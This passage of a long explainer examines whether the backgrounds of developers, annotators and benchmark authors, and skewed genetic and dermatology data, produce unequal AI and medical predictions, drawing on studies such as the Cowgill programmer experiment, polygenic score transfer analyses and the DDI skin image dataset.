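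Testing the effect of leaders' gender would be much harder. Funders would have to randomly assign equally qualified women and men to lead projects whose topics were already fixed, but early enough for the leaders to write the eligibility rules and hire the staff. With as much variation between trials as Gupta and colleagues found, the test would need about 430 trials to have the same chance of detecting the same difference.

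For AI training data, a funder could recruit developers and randomly assign them to mixed or homogeneous teams. Each team would get the same funding and build a dataset for the same task, choosing from the same hospital archives. Comparing the datasets with the archives would show which patients each team had left out.

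## Do annotators' and developers' backgrounds change labels and models?

People who blame homogeneous teams for bias expect labels and models to vary with their makers' backgrounds. Researchers at Columbia University tested this in an experiment with developers, but they randomly assigned the developers' data and not their teammates.

### 400 engineers with the same task

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large university, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The data came from an international survey of adults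 who had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could check every prediction against a real score.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One received a representative sample as training data, and another received a biased sample. The team's abstract for a different conference, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (2020), describes the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. The other two groups got the same biased sample, one with a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other with the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. The researchers also varied the incentives for good work within each group, and had the engineers' programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

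In the experiment, biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Representative data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had better data. Women, minority engineers and people with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did not write measurably less biased code. However, errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Programs by two men were more likely to be wrong about the same people than programs by a man and a woman. Correlated errors are easy to confuse with biased code, and VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the experiment.

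The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. *I'm Not Confident in Debiasing AI Systems Since I Know Too Little* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work finding that male AI developers are less aware of gender bias than female ones. The engineers' results complicate that finding, because women may well be more aware of gender bias and still write equally biased code. Zhou and colleagues' tutorials on gender bias improved the awareness and knowledge of 18 people, but the study did not measure whether their code improved.

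The experiment supports the access view more than the view that blames teams, but it tests only part of each. The engineers did not collect the data, so the experiment cannot show whether a different team would have gathered a better sample. The labels were test scores, so nobody could choose a bad proxy. The task was to predict mathematics scores, and knowledge of a patient group might matter more in medicine.

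Only about 20 of the roughly 400 engineers (5%) were Black or Latino. Comparing them with the other 380 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.64 standard deviations, which is large. For women, who were 29% of the engineers, the threshold is about 0.31. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that women did not write much less biased code, but weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers.

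### Why correlated errors matter

A mixed team can do better than a homogeneous one even if none of its members is less biased. Suppose two engineers' predictions are equally good, so that their errors have the same variance, s², and let r be the correlation between their errors. The variance of the average of the two errors is

(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2.

With s² = 1, the variance is 0.9 when r = 0.8 and 0.6 when r = 0.2. Adding a second engineer therefore removes a tenth of the variance if the two make mostly the same mistakes, and two-fifths if they make different ones.

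The table extends this to larger teams, using illustrative correlations of 0.8 between engineers of the same gender and 0.2 between a man and a woman.

| Whose predictions the team averages | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 1.00 |
| Two men | 0.90 |
| A man and a woman | 0.60 |
| Ten men | 0.82 |
| Five men and five women | 0.52 |

On these assumptions, one man and one woman do better than ten men or ten women, because the benefit comes from having both.

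Averaging predictions reduces scatter but does not remove an error they all share, such as predicting women's scores five points too low. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women's code was less biased than men's, so mixed teams might make more accurate predictions overall but leave the gap between subgroups about the same.

The "teams" in the experiment were also combinations of programs that people had written separately. Real teammates talk to each other and usually build one program together. They might catch each other's mistakes, which would help more than averaging, or settle on a single approach and lose the benefit of making different errors.

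### Offensive language and other matters of judgement

Dataset makers often combine several annotators' labels by averaging them or taking a majority vote, so the choice of annotators affects the labels when groups of annotators judge differently. Such a difference doesn't show that either group is wrong, because judgement tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, usually have no independent answer to check against.

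Research on offensive language is the most extensive. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four collections of online comments that annotators had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness or toxicity. In the two collections they analysed in full, no sociodemographic trait by itself had a clear association with the ratings. An earlier analysis of one of these had found differences between sociodemographic groups. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they allowed for some individuals being harsher than others. In that collection, 262 annotators made 13,036 ratings, or about 50 each. If one older annotator is harsh about everything, treating her 50 ratings as independent evidence may make her harshness look like an effect of age.

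Combinations of traits did matter. In the hate speech collection, among conservatives, older annotators tended to give lower ratings than younger ones, but among liberals they gave higher ratings. Comparing annotators by age alone would have averaged out these differences. In the other collection, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

These patterns may not hold for other annotators. For a third collection, Maurer and colleagues split 4,309 annotators at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two panels matched to the population by age, sex and country may therefore still produce different labels. The method is designed to ignore small and uncertain effects, so it may have missed some weak demographic effects.

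*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports much larger differences in how people label sexism in tweets. Compared with white annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of labeling a tweet sexist, and Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds. Yet 92% of the variation in labels came from the tweets, and the remaining 8% came from demographics and random error combined.

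Both findings can be true because an odds ratio changes probabilities most in borderline cases. With an odds ratio of 5.5, if a white annotator has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator has about an 85% chance. If the white annotator's chance is 99%, the Black annotator's is 99.8%. The choice of annotators could therefore change many labels in a dataset of hard cases, but would change few in a dataset of mostly clear-cut tweets. It would make sense to spend more on extra annotators from different groups for the hard cases. Annotators from Africa were also far less likely than others to label tweets sexist, so country and race can have opposite effects.

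Researchers who try to predict individual annotators' labels also disagree about whether demographics help. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) finds no relevant association between labels and annotators' backgrounds. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that background helps explain labels of toxic comments, using the same dataset from which an earlier team had concluded the opposite. Since the same labels led to both conclusions, the choice of statistical model probably explains some of the disagreement, and any effect is unlikely to be both large and simple.

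Age seems to matter more than ethnicity when people judge chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of anonymous models and pick the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

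Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different things. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it matters who the participants are.

### Pain and skin tone

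Judging pain from a face is closer to medical annotation. Liu, Chuang and Wang (2024), in *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, showed 162 Chinese adults photographs of Black, white and East Asian people and asked them to rate each person's pain from 0 to 10. After adjusting for visible facial movements, they found that observers rated pain about 1.5 points higher for Black people and about one point higher for white people than for East Asian people. Male and female observers' ratings did not differ overall.

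The observers were strictest with people of their own broad racial group. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier research in which both Black and white caregivers believed that Black patients feel less pain. Matching annotators to patients by race may therefore leave a bias in place or introduce one. But all the observers were Chinese, so the study cannot show that observers from elsewhere would have rated the same faces differently.

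Skin tone is useful because researchers can check people's visual judgments of it with an instrument. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, asked 1,523 people to match the skin in photographs of eight people to one of two colour scales. The researchers had measured the photographed people's skin with a colorimeter, a device that records colour under a standard light. They expressed the errors in units of lightness, and human skin ranges from about 30 to 70 of these units.

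White raters judged the faces to be darker than Black raters did, by the equivalent of 2.1 units on one scale and 2.7 on the other. Raters of every race made a much larger error based on the race of the person in the photograph. They saw Black people as darker than white people with equally light skin, by 13.3 units on one scale and 17.6 on the other. Replacing half of an all-white panel with Black raters would change the average rating by little more than one unit and leave nearly all of this larger error. The exact size of the larger error is uncertain because it was estimated from four Black and four white faces.

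The rater's race mattered more in a separate part of the study, where people rated their own skin. White people rated their skin as lighter than Black people with equally light skin rated theirs, by 6.0 units on one scale and 8.6 on the other. Showing the colour scale on a white background instead of a grey one also shifted people's answers by more than five units. For a dataset meant to test pulse oximeters, it would be better to buy a colorimeter than to recruit a more varied panel of raters.

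Annotators' training can also change what they think the question means. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin tone visible in the image, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the tone of skin not exposed to the sun. Clearer instructions could fix that disagreement without changing who does the labelling.

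### Who writes the benchmarks

Benchmark authors decide what to ask, even though the answers can usually be checked. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks. Of the 29 that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them, and none reported age, gender or ethnicity. The papers that said where annotators came from named the United States, Canada or North America in general. Thirteen of the 30 papers had at least one author from the Allen Institute for AI.

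The scientific benchmarks give more detail about expertise than about demographics. People with doctorates wrote GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and its makers say the writers tended to call scientists "he". Experts at European universities, hospitals and research institutes wrote BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark.

The questions are also skewed. In the benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues could analyse, most of the places mentioned were in North America and Western Europe, and most benchmarks mentioned more men than women. In some cases the source material is an obvious cause. Many questions came from Wikipedia, which has its own gaps. One benchmark, DROP, drew on summaries of American football games, where even a varied group of question writers would probably have found few women to ask about.

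In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the question writers seem to have had more freedom. Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions with words such as "he" or "man" and 49 with words such as "she" or "woman". But the writers' gender is unknown, and women may also write "he" by default. Without information about the annotators, the researchers could not test whether annotators' identities had caused any of these skews.

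More recent medical benchmarks draw on doctors' daily work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) uses 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and 149 American physicians graded the answers. These questions are probably more realistic than exam questions, but they reflect the concerns of people who already use that tool. OpenEvidence was also one of the four systems tested, and its developer helped plan the data collection.

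### Do different authors and annotators change the rankings?

Groups of annotators can disagree about many individual answers and still rank models in the same order. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. The groups differed in expertise rather than demography. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, yet both sets of labels put the six models in the same order.

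The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically changed the gap between two models by 2.6 percentage points. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that if models were spread evenly over the same range of scores, the probability of at least one changing place would be 0.28 with six models, 0.86 with ten and nearly 1 with 20. The disagreements can affect a model trained on the individual labels whether or not the ranking changes.

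Replacing human annotators with AI does not make labels neutral. Three AI models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. AI models now also write benchmarks, and *BenchBench* (2026) examined whether a model's score changes when a model from its own family wrote the test. The effect was measurable but usually modest. How closely the tests agreed on the ranking of models varied sharply with the kind of test.

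Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) provide the best medical comparison in *AfriMed-QA*. They gathered more than 15,000 questions from 621 contributors at over 60 medical schools, mostly in Africa, and told the clinicians among them to use African sources and leave out material from American exams. They then compared 29 models on African experts' multiple-choice questions and on MedQA, which uses questions from the American medical licensing exam. The models date from 2024 and are well behind today's.

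GPT-4o, the best model on both tests, scored 88.1% on the American questions and 79.3% on the African ones. The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. The top four models were in the same order on both tests. The rank correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.97, where 1 means identical order. The biggest exception was OpenBioLLM 70B, a biomedical model that rose from 18th place to tenth. Formatting may explain part of this rise, because the researchers' software could not extract 153 of the model's answers in one version of the test.

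A developer choosing among the leading models would therefore have made the same choice with either test, but with the American one would have overestimated how well the best model answers African doctors' questions. The comparison does not show that the question writers' backgrounds caused the difference. The African questions covered a different mix of specialties and local patterns of disease, and some may have been harder. Olatunji and colleagues also asked for questions relevant to African healthcare, and American doctors with the same instructions and textbooks might have written similar ones.

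## Do skewed genetic data give unequal predictions?

In genetics, researchers can test more directly whether a skewed sample makes predictions worse for the people it leaves out. About nine in ten GWAS participants have European ancestry, and researchers can measure how much accuracy a tool built from their DNA loses in other groups. Mascalzoni, Niedbalski and colleagues (2026), in *A call to action for an equitable global genomic system*, argue that findings from such data often translate poorly, which leads to misclassified variants and less accurate estimates of risk. The evidence for this is strong for polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants, and weaker for programs that assess one variant at a time.

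### How a polygenic score works

A *polygenic score* predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. People inherit DNA from both parents, so they usually carry 0, 1 or 2 copies of any given variant. If x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant and b₁ is its effect per copy as estimated in a GWAS, the score is

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Suppose three variants change height by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5 centimetres per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4 centimetres. Real scores use from a few dozen to more than a million variants. Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy by the share of a trait's variation that the score accounts for.

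Polygenic scores are much less accurate outside the population that supplied the data. In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) cite a 2019 analysis led by the geneticist Alicia Martin, which found that the scores were about 37% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry than in Europeans, 50% less accurate in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% less accurate in people of African ancestry.

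Other works express the African figure as a ratio. *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* reports 4.5-fold lower accuracy, or a 78% loss. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, a paper on clinical genetics, attributes a 4.9-fold drop to Martin's team, and Navoly also gives "up to 4.9-fold". The discrepancy matters little, because a 4.9-fold drop is an 80% loss.

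### Why scores transfer poorly

A GWAS rarely identifies the variant that affects a trait. People inherit DNA in blocks, so nearby variants tend to occur together. Geneticists call this correlation *linkage disequilibrium*. Because of it, a study may pick out a variant that doesn't affect the trait but serves as a *tag* for a nearby one that does.

The blocks differ between populations. Each generation reshuffles DNA and breaks up some of the blocks. Navoly explains that the groups who left Africa 50,000 to 100,000 years ago shrank sharply, which reduced their genetic diversity, and their descendants have longer blocks than people in Africa. A tag that works well in Britain may therefore work badly in Nigeria.

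Wang and colleagues give an example. Suppose the squared correlation between a tag and the causal variant is 0.8 in the population where researchers found the tag and 0.6 in another. The tag then accounts for

1 − 0.6 / 0.8 = 25%

less of the variation in the second population, even if the causal variant has exactly the same effect in both.

Variants also differ in frequency between populations. A variant's contribution to the variation in a score depends on its frequency through the factor 2p(1 − p) from the earlier calculation of statistical power. If 40% of chromosomes carry a variant in one population and 5% in another, the factor falls from 0.48 to 0.095, so the variant accounts for about a fifth as much variation in the second population. A GWAS of the first population is also likely to miss variants that are common only in the second.

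In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) used British data to build a genetic score that predicts a person's count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. When they applied it to patients in Los Angeles, the score tended to predict higher counts for people who were genetically more distant from the British sample, although their measured counts tended to be slightly lower. Neutrophil counts tend to be lower in people of African ancestry, partly because of a variant known as Duffy-null, which is rare in white British people and missing from the score.

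Wang and colleagues simulated traits using the real DNA of about 352,000 UK Biobank participants to find out how much tagging and frequency matter by themselves. They gave every causal variant the same effect in every population, so only tagging and frequency could make the scores less accurate. The table compares their results with the losses Martin's team measured.

| Ancestry | Measured loss (Martin's team) | Simulated loss (Wang and colleagues) |
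|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 37% | 9% |
| East Asian | 50% | 23% |
| African | 78% | 54% |

The comparison is rough because the simulated scores used only variants with very strong statistical support. It suggests that tagging and frequency account for most of the loss in people of African ancestry and a smaller part in people of Asian ancestry. For body mass index and type 2 diabetes, Wang and colleagues estimate that the two factors explain 70% to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry. Differences in the effects of variants, or in people's environments, could explain the rest.

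Recruiting more Europeans would make scores more accurate in every population but widen the gap in accuracy. When Wang and colleagues varied the size of the simulated European GWAS between 100,000 and 300,000 people, accuracy rose in the same proportion in every population. If a larger study doubled the variation a score explains in Europeans from 10% to 20%, the figure for people of African ancestry would rise from 4.6% to 9.2%, at the simulated ratio of 46%. The gap would grow from 5.4 to 10.8 percentage points.

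### Accuracy falls gradually

Prediction accuracy changes gradually with ancestry, without the sharp boundaries that averages for whole continents suggest. Ding and colleagues built genetic scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They calculated each patient's *genetic distance* from the centre of the British sample, using 20 measures that summarise the main patterns of genetic variation. Estimated accuracy fell steadily as distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.95 between the two.

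Accuracy fell within ancestry groups as well as between them. Among patients of European ancestry, scores were on average 14% less accurate for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. For height, the most distant tenth of European patients and the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients had the same estimated accuracy. Another 6% of patients did not fit any of the usual ancestry groups, so their doctors could not have used a table of accuracy by group. For these patients, the estimated accuracy of the height score ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, where 1 means that the score captures the genetic part of height perfectly.

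The correlation of −0.95 partly reflects the method, because Ding and colleagues calculated the scores' accuracy for each patient using a formula that depends heavily on genetic distance. The formula also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so the estimates are upper limits. Tests against measured traits are more convincing. When the researchers grouped patients by genetic distance and compared the scores with the patients' actual heights, accuracy still fell as distance increased (correlation −0.92). *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) reports a similar decline in All of Us for scores that predict whether people take up smoking, with a correlation of −0.96 for scores built from European data and −0.33 for those built from African data.

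In a simulation, Ding and colleagues trained polygenic scores on 5,000 people of Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry. Accuracy again fell with genetic distance from the training group, so the decline is not unique to scores trained on Europeans.

"African" is too broad a category for deciding whose data to collect. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) found that the accuracy of polygenic scores varies as much between African populations as it does between continents outside Africa. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (2026) tested seven scores on 3,180 people in an African cohort called MEIRU. The best score was built from data on southern Africans, who were genetically close to the cohort. But it explained only 0.11% of the variation in kidney function, and its lead over the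 other scores could be due to chance. *Driving Global Health equity* gives stronger support for collecting local data. It reports that scores built from African data predicted blood fats better in other sub-Saharan Africans than scores built from European data did, even though the African scores used fewer variants.

### Lower accuracy and lower benefit

A genetic score that is less accurate for one group can still be as useful to that group as to others. *Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score* (2026) studied a score for type 2 diabetes in large American cohorts. The score had a weaker association with new cases of diabetes in African Americans than in European Americans. But adding it to the usual clinical measurements improved prediction by similar amounts in both groups, because the benefit also depends on how well those measurements work and how common the disease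 is. This is one score for one disease, but it shows that comparing a score's accuracy between groups is a poor substitute for measuring how much it benefits patients in each group.

Even so, clinicians cannot safely compare raw scores between groups. In Ding and colleagues' data, scores rose or fell with genetic distance for 82 of the 84 traits. For 30 traits, including neutrophil count, the scores moved in the opposite direction from the measured trait. A single cut-off for "high risk" could therefore flag too many people in one group and too few in another. In the diabetes study, a statistical adjustment for ancestry removed most of the difference in average scores between African Americans and European Americans. Such an adjustment makes scores easier to compare, but it can't account for variants that the original GWAS missed.

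### Programs that judge one variant at a time

Many rare diseases result from a single harmful change in one gene. A *variant effect predictor* is a program that estimates how likely a genetic variant is to cause disease. Clinicians combine its output with other evidence to classify a variant as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. If the evidence is insufficient, they call the variant a variant of uncertain significance, and the patient gets no diagnosis from it.

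There is good reason to expect these programs to be less biased than polygenic scores, because many of them use evidence that hardly depends on which humans gave DNA. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 predictors and found that 64% use evolutionary conservation. A change is more likely to do harm at a position in a gene that has stayed the same in mice, whales and humans.

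Other information that the programs use does depend on whose DNA researchers have sequenced. Many programs learn from ClinVar, a public archive of variants that laboratories have labelled as pathogenic or benign, and Bulloni and colleagues note that it over-represents people of European ancestry. A quarter of the predictors also use a variant's frequency in human populations, because a variant that is common in healthy people is unlikely to cause a severe disease. But if researchers have sequenced few people from the population where a variant is common, it will look rare, and a program may wrongly treat it as potentially harmful.

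Researchers disagree about how much the skew in genetic data matters. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 preprint by Pathak and colleagues, which found that some predictors trained or evaluated on clinical labels gave different ranges of scores for different ancestry groups. The differences were smaller for tools trained without population data, such as those that learn from laboratory experiments. Bulloni and colleagues also cite a comparison across 14 ancestry groups in which clinically trained predictors classified too many variants as harmful in non-European populations.

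Hoffing and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They counted the rare variants carried by 425,978 UK Biobank participants and scored the variants with three leading predictors. In a separate test, they ran the predictors on variants that ClinVar or another database had labelled, excluding any used to train them. They assigned each variant to every ancestry group in which gnomAD, a large reference database, had recorded it. Nearly all of the 15 comparisons between Europeans and other groups showed a statistically significant difference when they pooled all the variants, but the difference was significant in 5 of 42 comparisons limited to variants of similar frequency.

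### How a mix of frequencies can create a gap

A variant effect predictor gives a variant the same score whoever carries it, so it can be less accurate for one group only if that group's variants are different. A polygenic score, by contrast, can fail in one group because its tag variants are worse proxies for the causal variants there. The dispute over variant effect predictors is therefore about which variants each group contributes to the test.

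Hoffing and colleagues found that the predictors were much more accurate on very rare variants than on less rare ones, and that a larger sample contains more of the very rare ones. The European test set is therefore easier, since a variant that one person in 200,000 carries may well turn up among 400,000 Europeans but will almost certainly be absent from a sample of 1,000 people.

Suppose a predictor is right about 95% of very rare variants and 75% of less rare ones, in both group A and group B. In group A's test set, 80% of the variants are very rare, and in group B's 40% are. Overall accuracy is

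0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91% for group A, and

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 75% = 83% for group B.

The result is a subgroup gap of eight percentage points, although the program is equally accurate for both groups within each class of variant.

Whether the gap matters to patients depends on why the mixes differ. If group A's test set has more very rare variants only because researchers sequenced more people from group A, the gap doesn't show how well the program would work for a patient from either group. But if patients in group B really carry more of the variants that the program predicts less accurately, they will get more wrong answers, and grouping the variants by frequency would hide that disadvantage.

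A difference in mix also does not fully account for what Pathak and colleagues found when they applied different tools to human variants. The mix alone does not explain why label-trained tools showed larger differences than the others. It could if the label-trained tools' scores depend more strongly on frequency, but then the labels would be part of the cause. Such dependence is plausible because clinicians use rarity as evidence when they label variants.

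### When the frequencies are wrong

Hoffing and colleagues also acknowledge that frequencies are less certain for groups with fewer people in the databases. The largest group in gnomAD is over a hundred times the size of the smallest. Suppose one chromosome in 1,000 carries a variant. A sample of 1,000 people has 2,000 chromosomes, so a researcher would expect to find two copies. About one such sample in seven would contain no copies, and about one in seven would contain at least four, which would make the variant look at least twice as common as it is. In a sample of 100,000 people, the estimate would usually fall within 14% of the true frequency.

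Such errors put variants in the wrong frequency class. Suppose researchers misplace a fifth of group B's variants from each class, so that out of 100 variants they place 44 in the very rare class, of which 12 don't belong there. The program's accuracy in that class would appear to be

(32 × 95% + 12 × 75%) / 44 ≈ 89.5%

instead of 95%, which makes the program look biased against group B when it is not. The same errors can also hide a real bias. If the program were right about only 72% of group B's less rare variants, accuracy in that class would appear to be about 75%, because some easier variants have slipped in. Group B would then seem to do as well as group A.

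The finding of few differences has other weaknesses. A variant that gnomAD recorded in several populations counted towards each of them, so the groups' test sets overlapped, which makes their results more alike. Some groups were also small, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. On the other hand, five differences were significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, so some are probably real. Hoffing and colleagues describe the five differences as small and say they need further investigation. One member of the team, Predrag Radivojac, helped to develop two of the three predictors.

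The evidence does not support the claim that the leading predictors fail badly in non-Europeans, but it is too weak to show that they work equally well for everyone. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* (2024) reports that AlphaMissense, a predictor from Google DeepMind, ranked first in both UK Biobank and the far more diverse All of Us. The other predictors also ranked similarly in the two cohorts. This is somewhat reassuring, but as with the American and African medical questions, the ranking could stay the same even if every predictor were less accurate for some groups.

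### Equal accuracy can still leave more uncertainty

People of African ancestry have more genetic variation to interpret. In 4,780 genes linked to disease, Hoffing and colleagues counted an average of 161 rare protein-altering variants per participant of African ancestry, compared with 94 per participant of European ancestry. The number with strong computational evidence of harm was nearly the same in every ancestry group, at 1.6 to 1.8 per person. But the number that computational predictors could not classify as harmful or harmless ranged from 22.3 per person in the mixed American ancestry group to 34.9 in the African ancestry group.

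A predictor that is equally accurate on each kind of variant can therefore leave some patients with more unanswered questions. Dawood, Coyote-Maestas, Gallego Romero and their colleagues (2024) also found that uncertain classifications were more common in people of non-European ancestry. They recommend laboratory experiments that create thousands of versions of a gene and measure how well each one works. The results do not depend on whose DNA researchers have already collected, so they could also serve as fairer training data for new predictors. This approach improves the labels without requiring a change in who is sampled, but it only covers genes whose function researchers know how to measure in a laboratory.

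### Predicting gene activity from DNA

Most variants linked to common diseases lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and many seem to affect how active a gene is. *Sequence-to-function models* predict that activity from a long stretch of DNA. Developers train them mainly on activity measured in cells and tissues. To estimate a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compares the two predictions.

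In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, Sun, Mews and colleagues (June 2026) tested two leading models, Borzoi and AlphaGenome. They used blood samples from 224 African American, 209 Caribbean Hispanic and 235 non-Hispanic white participants in Alzheimer's disease research. For ordinary variants statistically linked to a gene's activity, the correlation between predicted and observed effects never exceeded 0.14 in any group. Even close to the start of a gene, the models got the direction of the effect right only 50% to 55% of the time. Tagging would produce this result, because many of the tested variants probably lay near the causal ones without affecting the gene's activity themselves.

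The researchers then used *fine-mapping*, a statistical method that estimates the probability that each variant is the causal one. They tested how well the models could separate variants with a probability of at least 90% from those below 1%.

| Group | AUC, Borzoi | AUC, AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 0.71 | 0.76 |

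Both models did best on the African American variants, although Europeans dominate much of the genetic data in this field. Sun and colleagues think the models did better here mainly because the test was more precise, and they warn against concluding that the models capture African American biology better. Shorter blocks make it easier to tell a causal variant from its neighbours. Fine-mapping narrowed each signal to an average of 22 candidate variants in African Americans, 44 in white participants and 53 in Caribbean Hispanics.

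A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.86 in two groups, but 90% of the supposedly causal variants really are causal in one group and only 70% in the other. If the model does no better than chance on the mislabelled ones, the measured AUC is

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82 in the first group, and

0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75 in the second.

Differences in labels can thus produce a gap of about the observed size even if the model works equally well for each group. If a model were somewhat worse on African American variants, their clearer labels might more than offset this weakness and hide it. The groups were also small, with only 51 to 130 high-probability variants in each of these tests.

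### The wrong variants for a drug dose

Mascalzoni and colleagues note that population-specific variants can also affect how patients respond to treatment. The blood thinner warfarin is a well-known example. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The right dose varies widely from person to person, partly because of differences in CYP2C9, a gene for an enzyme that breaks the drug down.

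Early genetic dosing formulas included two variants of this gene that slow the breakdown of warfarin and are most common in people of European ancestry. They left out several others that have a similar effect and are more common in people of African ancestry. For a patient with one of the missing variants, the formula would assume a normal rate of breakdown and could recommend too high a dose.

The COAG trial, published in 2013, randomly assigned about 1,000 American patients to a formula that used genetic information or one that used only clinical information. During the first four weeks, patients in both groups spent about 45% of the time with their blood clotting in the target range. But Black patients spent only 35.2% of the time in range with the genetic formula, compared with 43.5% with the clinical one.

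The missing variants are a likely reason for the difference, but the trial did not test this. Geneticists had described several of them before the trial began, so a lack of data cannot fully explain why the formula left them out. For Black patients in the trial, a formula that used no genetic information worked better than one with an incomplete list of variants.

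## Does adding under-represented patients improve medical image models?

Developers of medical image models can change the mix of patients in a training set within hours and test how well the model works for each group, whereas recruiting a genetic cohort takes years. *Rebalancing* means changing the mix or weight of groups in training data. If unbalanced samples are the main cause of performance gaps between groups, rebalancing should close those gaps.

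### Dark skin in public image collections

Dermatology is the obvious place to start because skin tone is visible in the image. Researchers usually record it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and the systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes doubts about whether it measures skin tone reliably enough for fairness tests.

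Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, combined 29 public collections containing a total of 1,135,082 images. They estimate that skin types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of people who see a dermatologist worldwide. Children make up 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of patients. The collections have grown by more than a million images since 2017. The range of diseases they show on light skin has kept widening, but the range on dark skin has hardly changed.

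The 5.8% is less certain than it looks. The collections recorded skin type for fewer than 3% of the images, so the team trained a model to infer the rest. Suppose the model recognises 90% of dark-skinned images and mistakes 3% of the others for dark. A true share of 3.2% would then appear as

0.9 × 3.2% + 0.03 × 96.8% ≈ 5.8%.

In a check on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another, which gives more reason to trust the model than the labels. An error of this size would not change the conclusion that dark skin is under-represented.

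### A test on light and dark skin

Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset to allow a fair comparison. For each lesion from a Black patient at Stanford's clinics, they looked for a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis, the same sex and a similar age. The first version had 440 images, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, including 208 of skin types I and II and 207 of types V and VI.

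The team ran three programs that sort lesions into benign and malignant.

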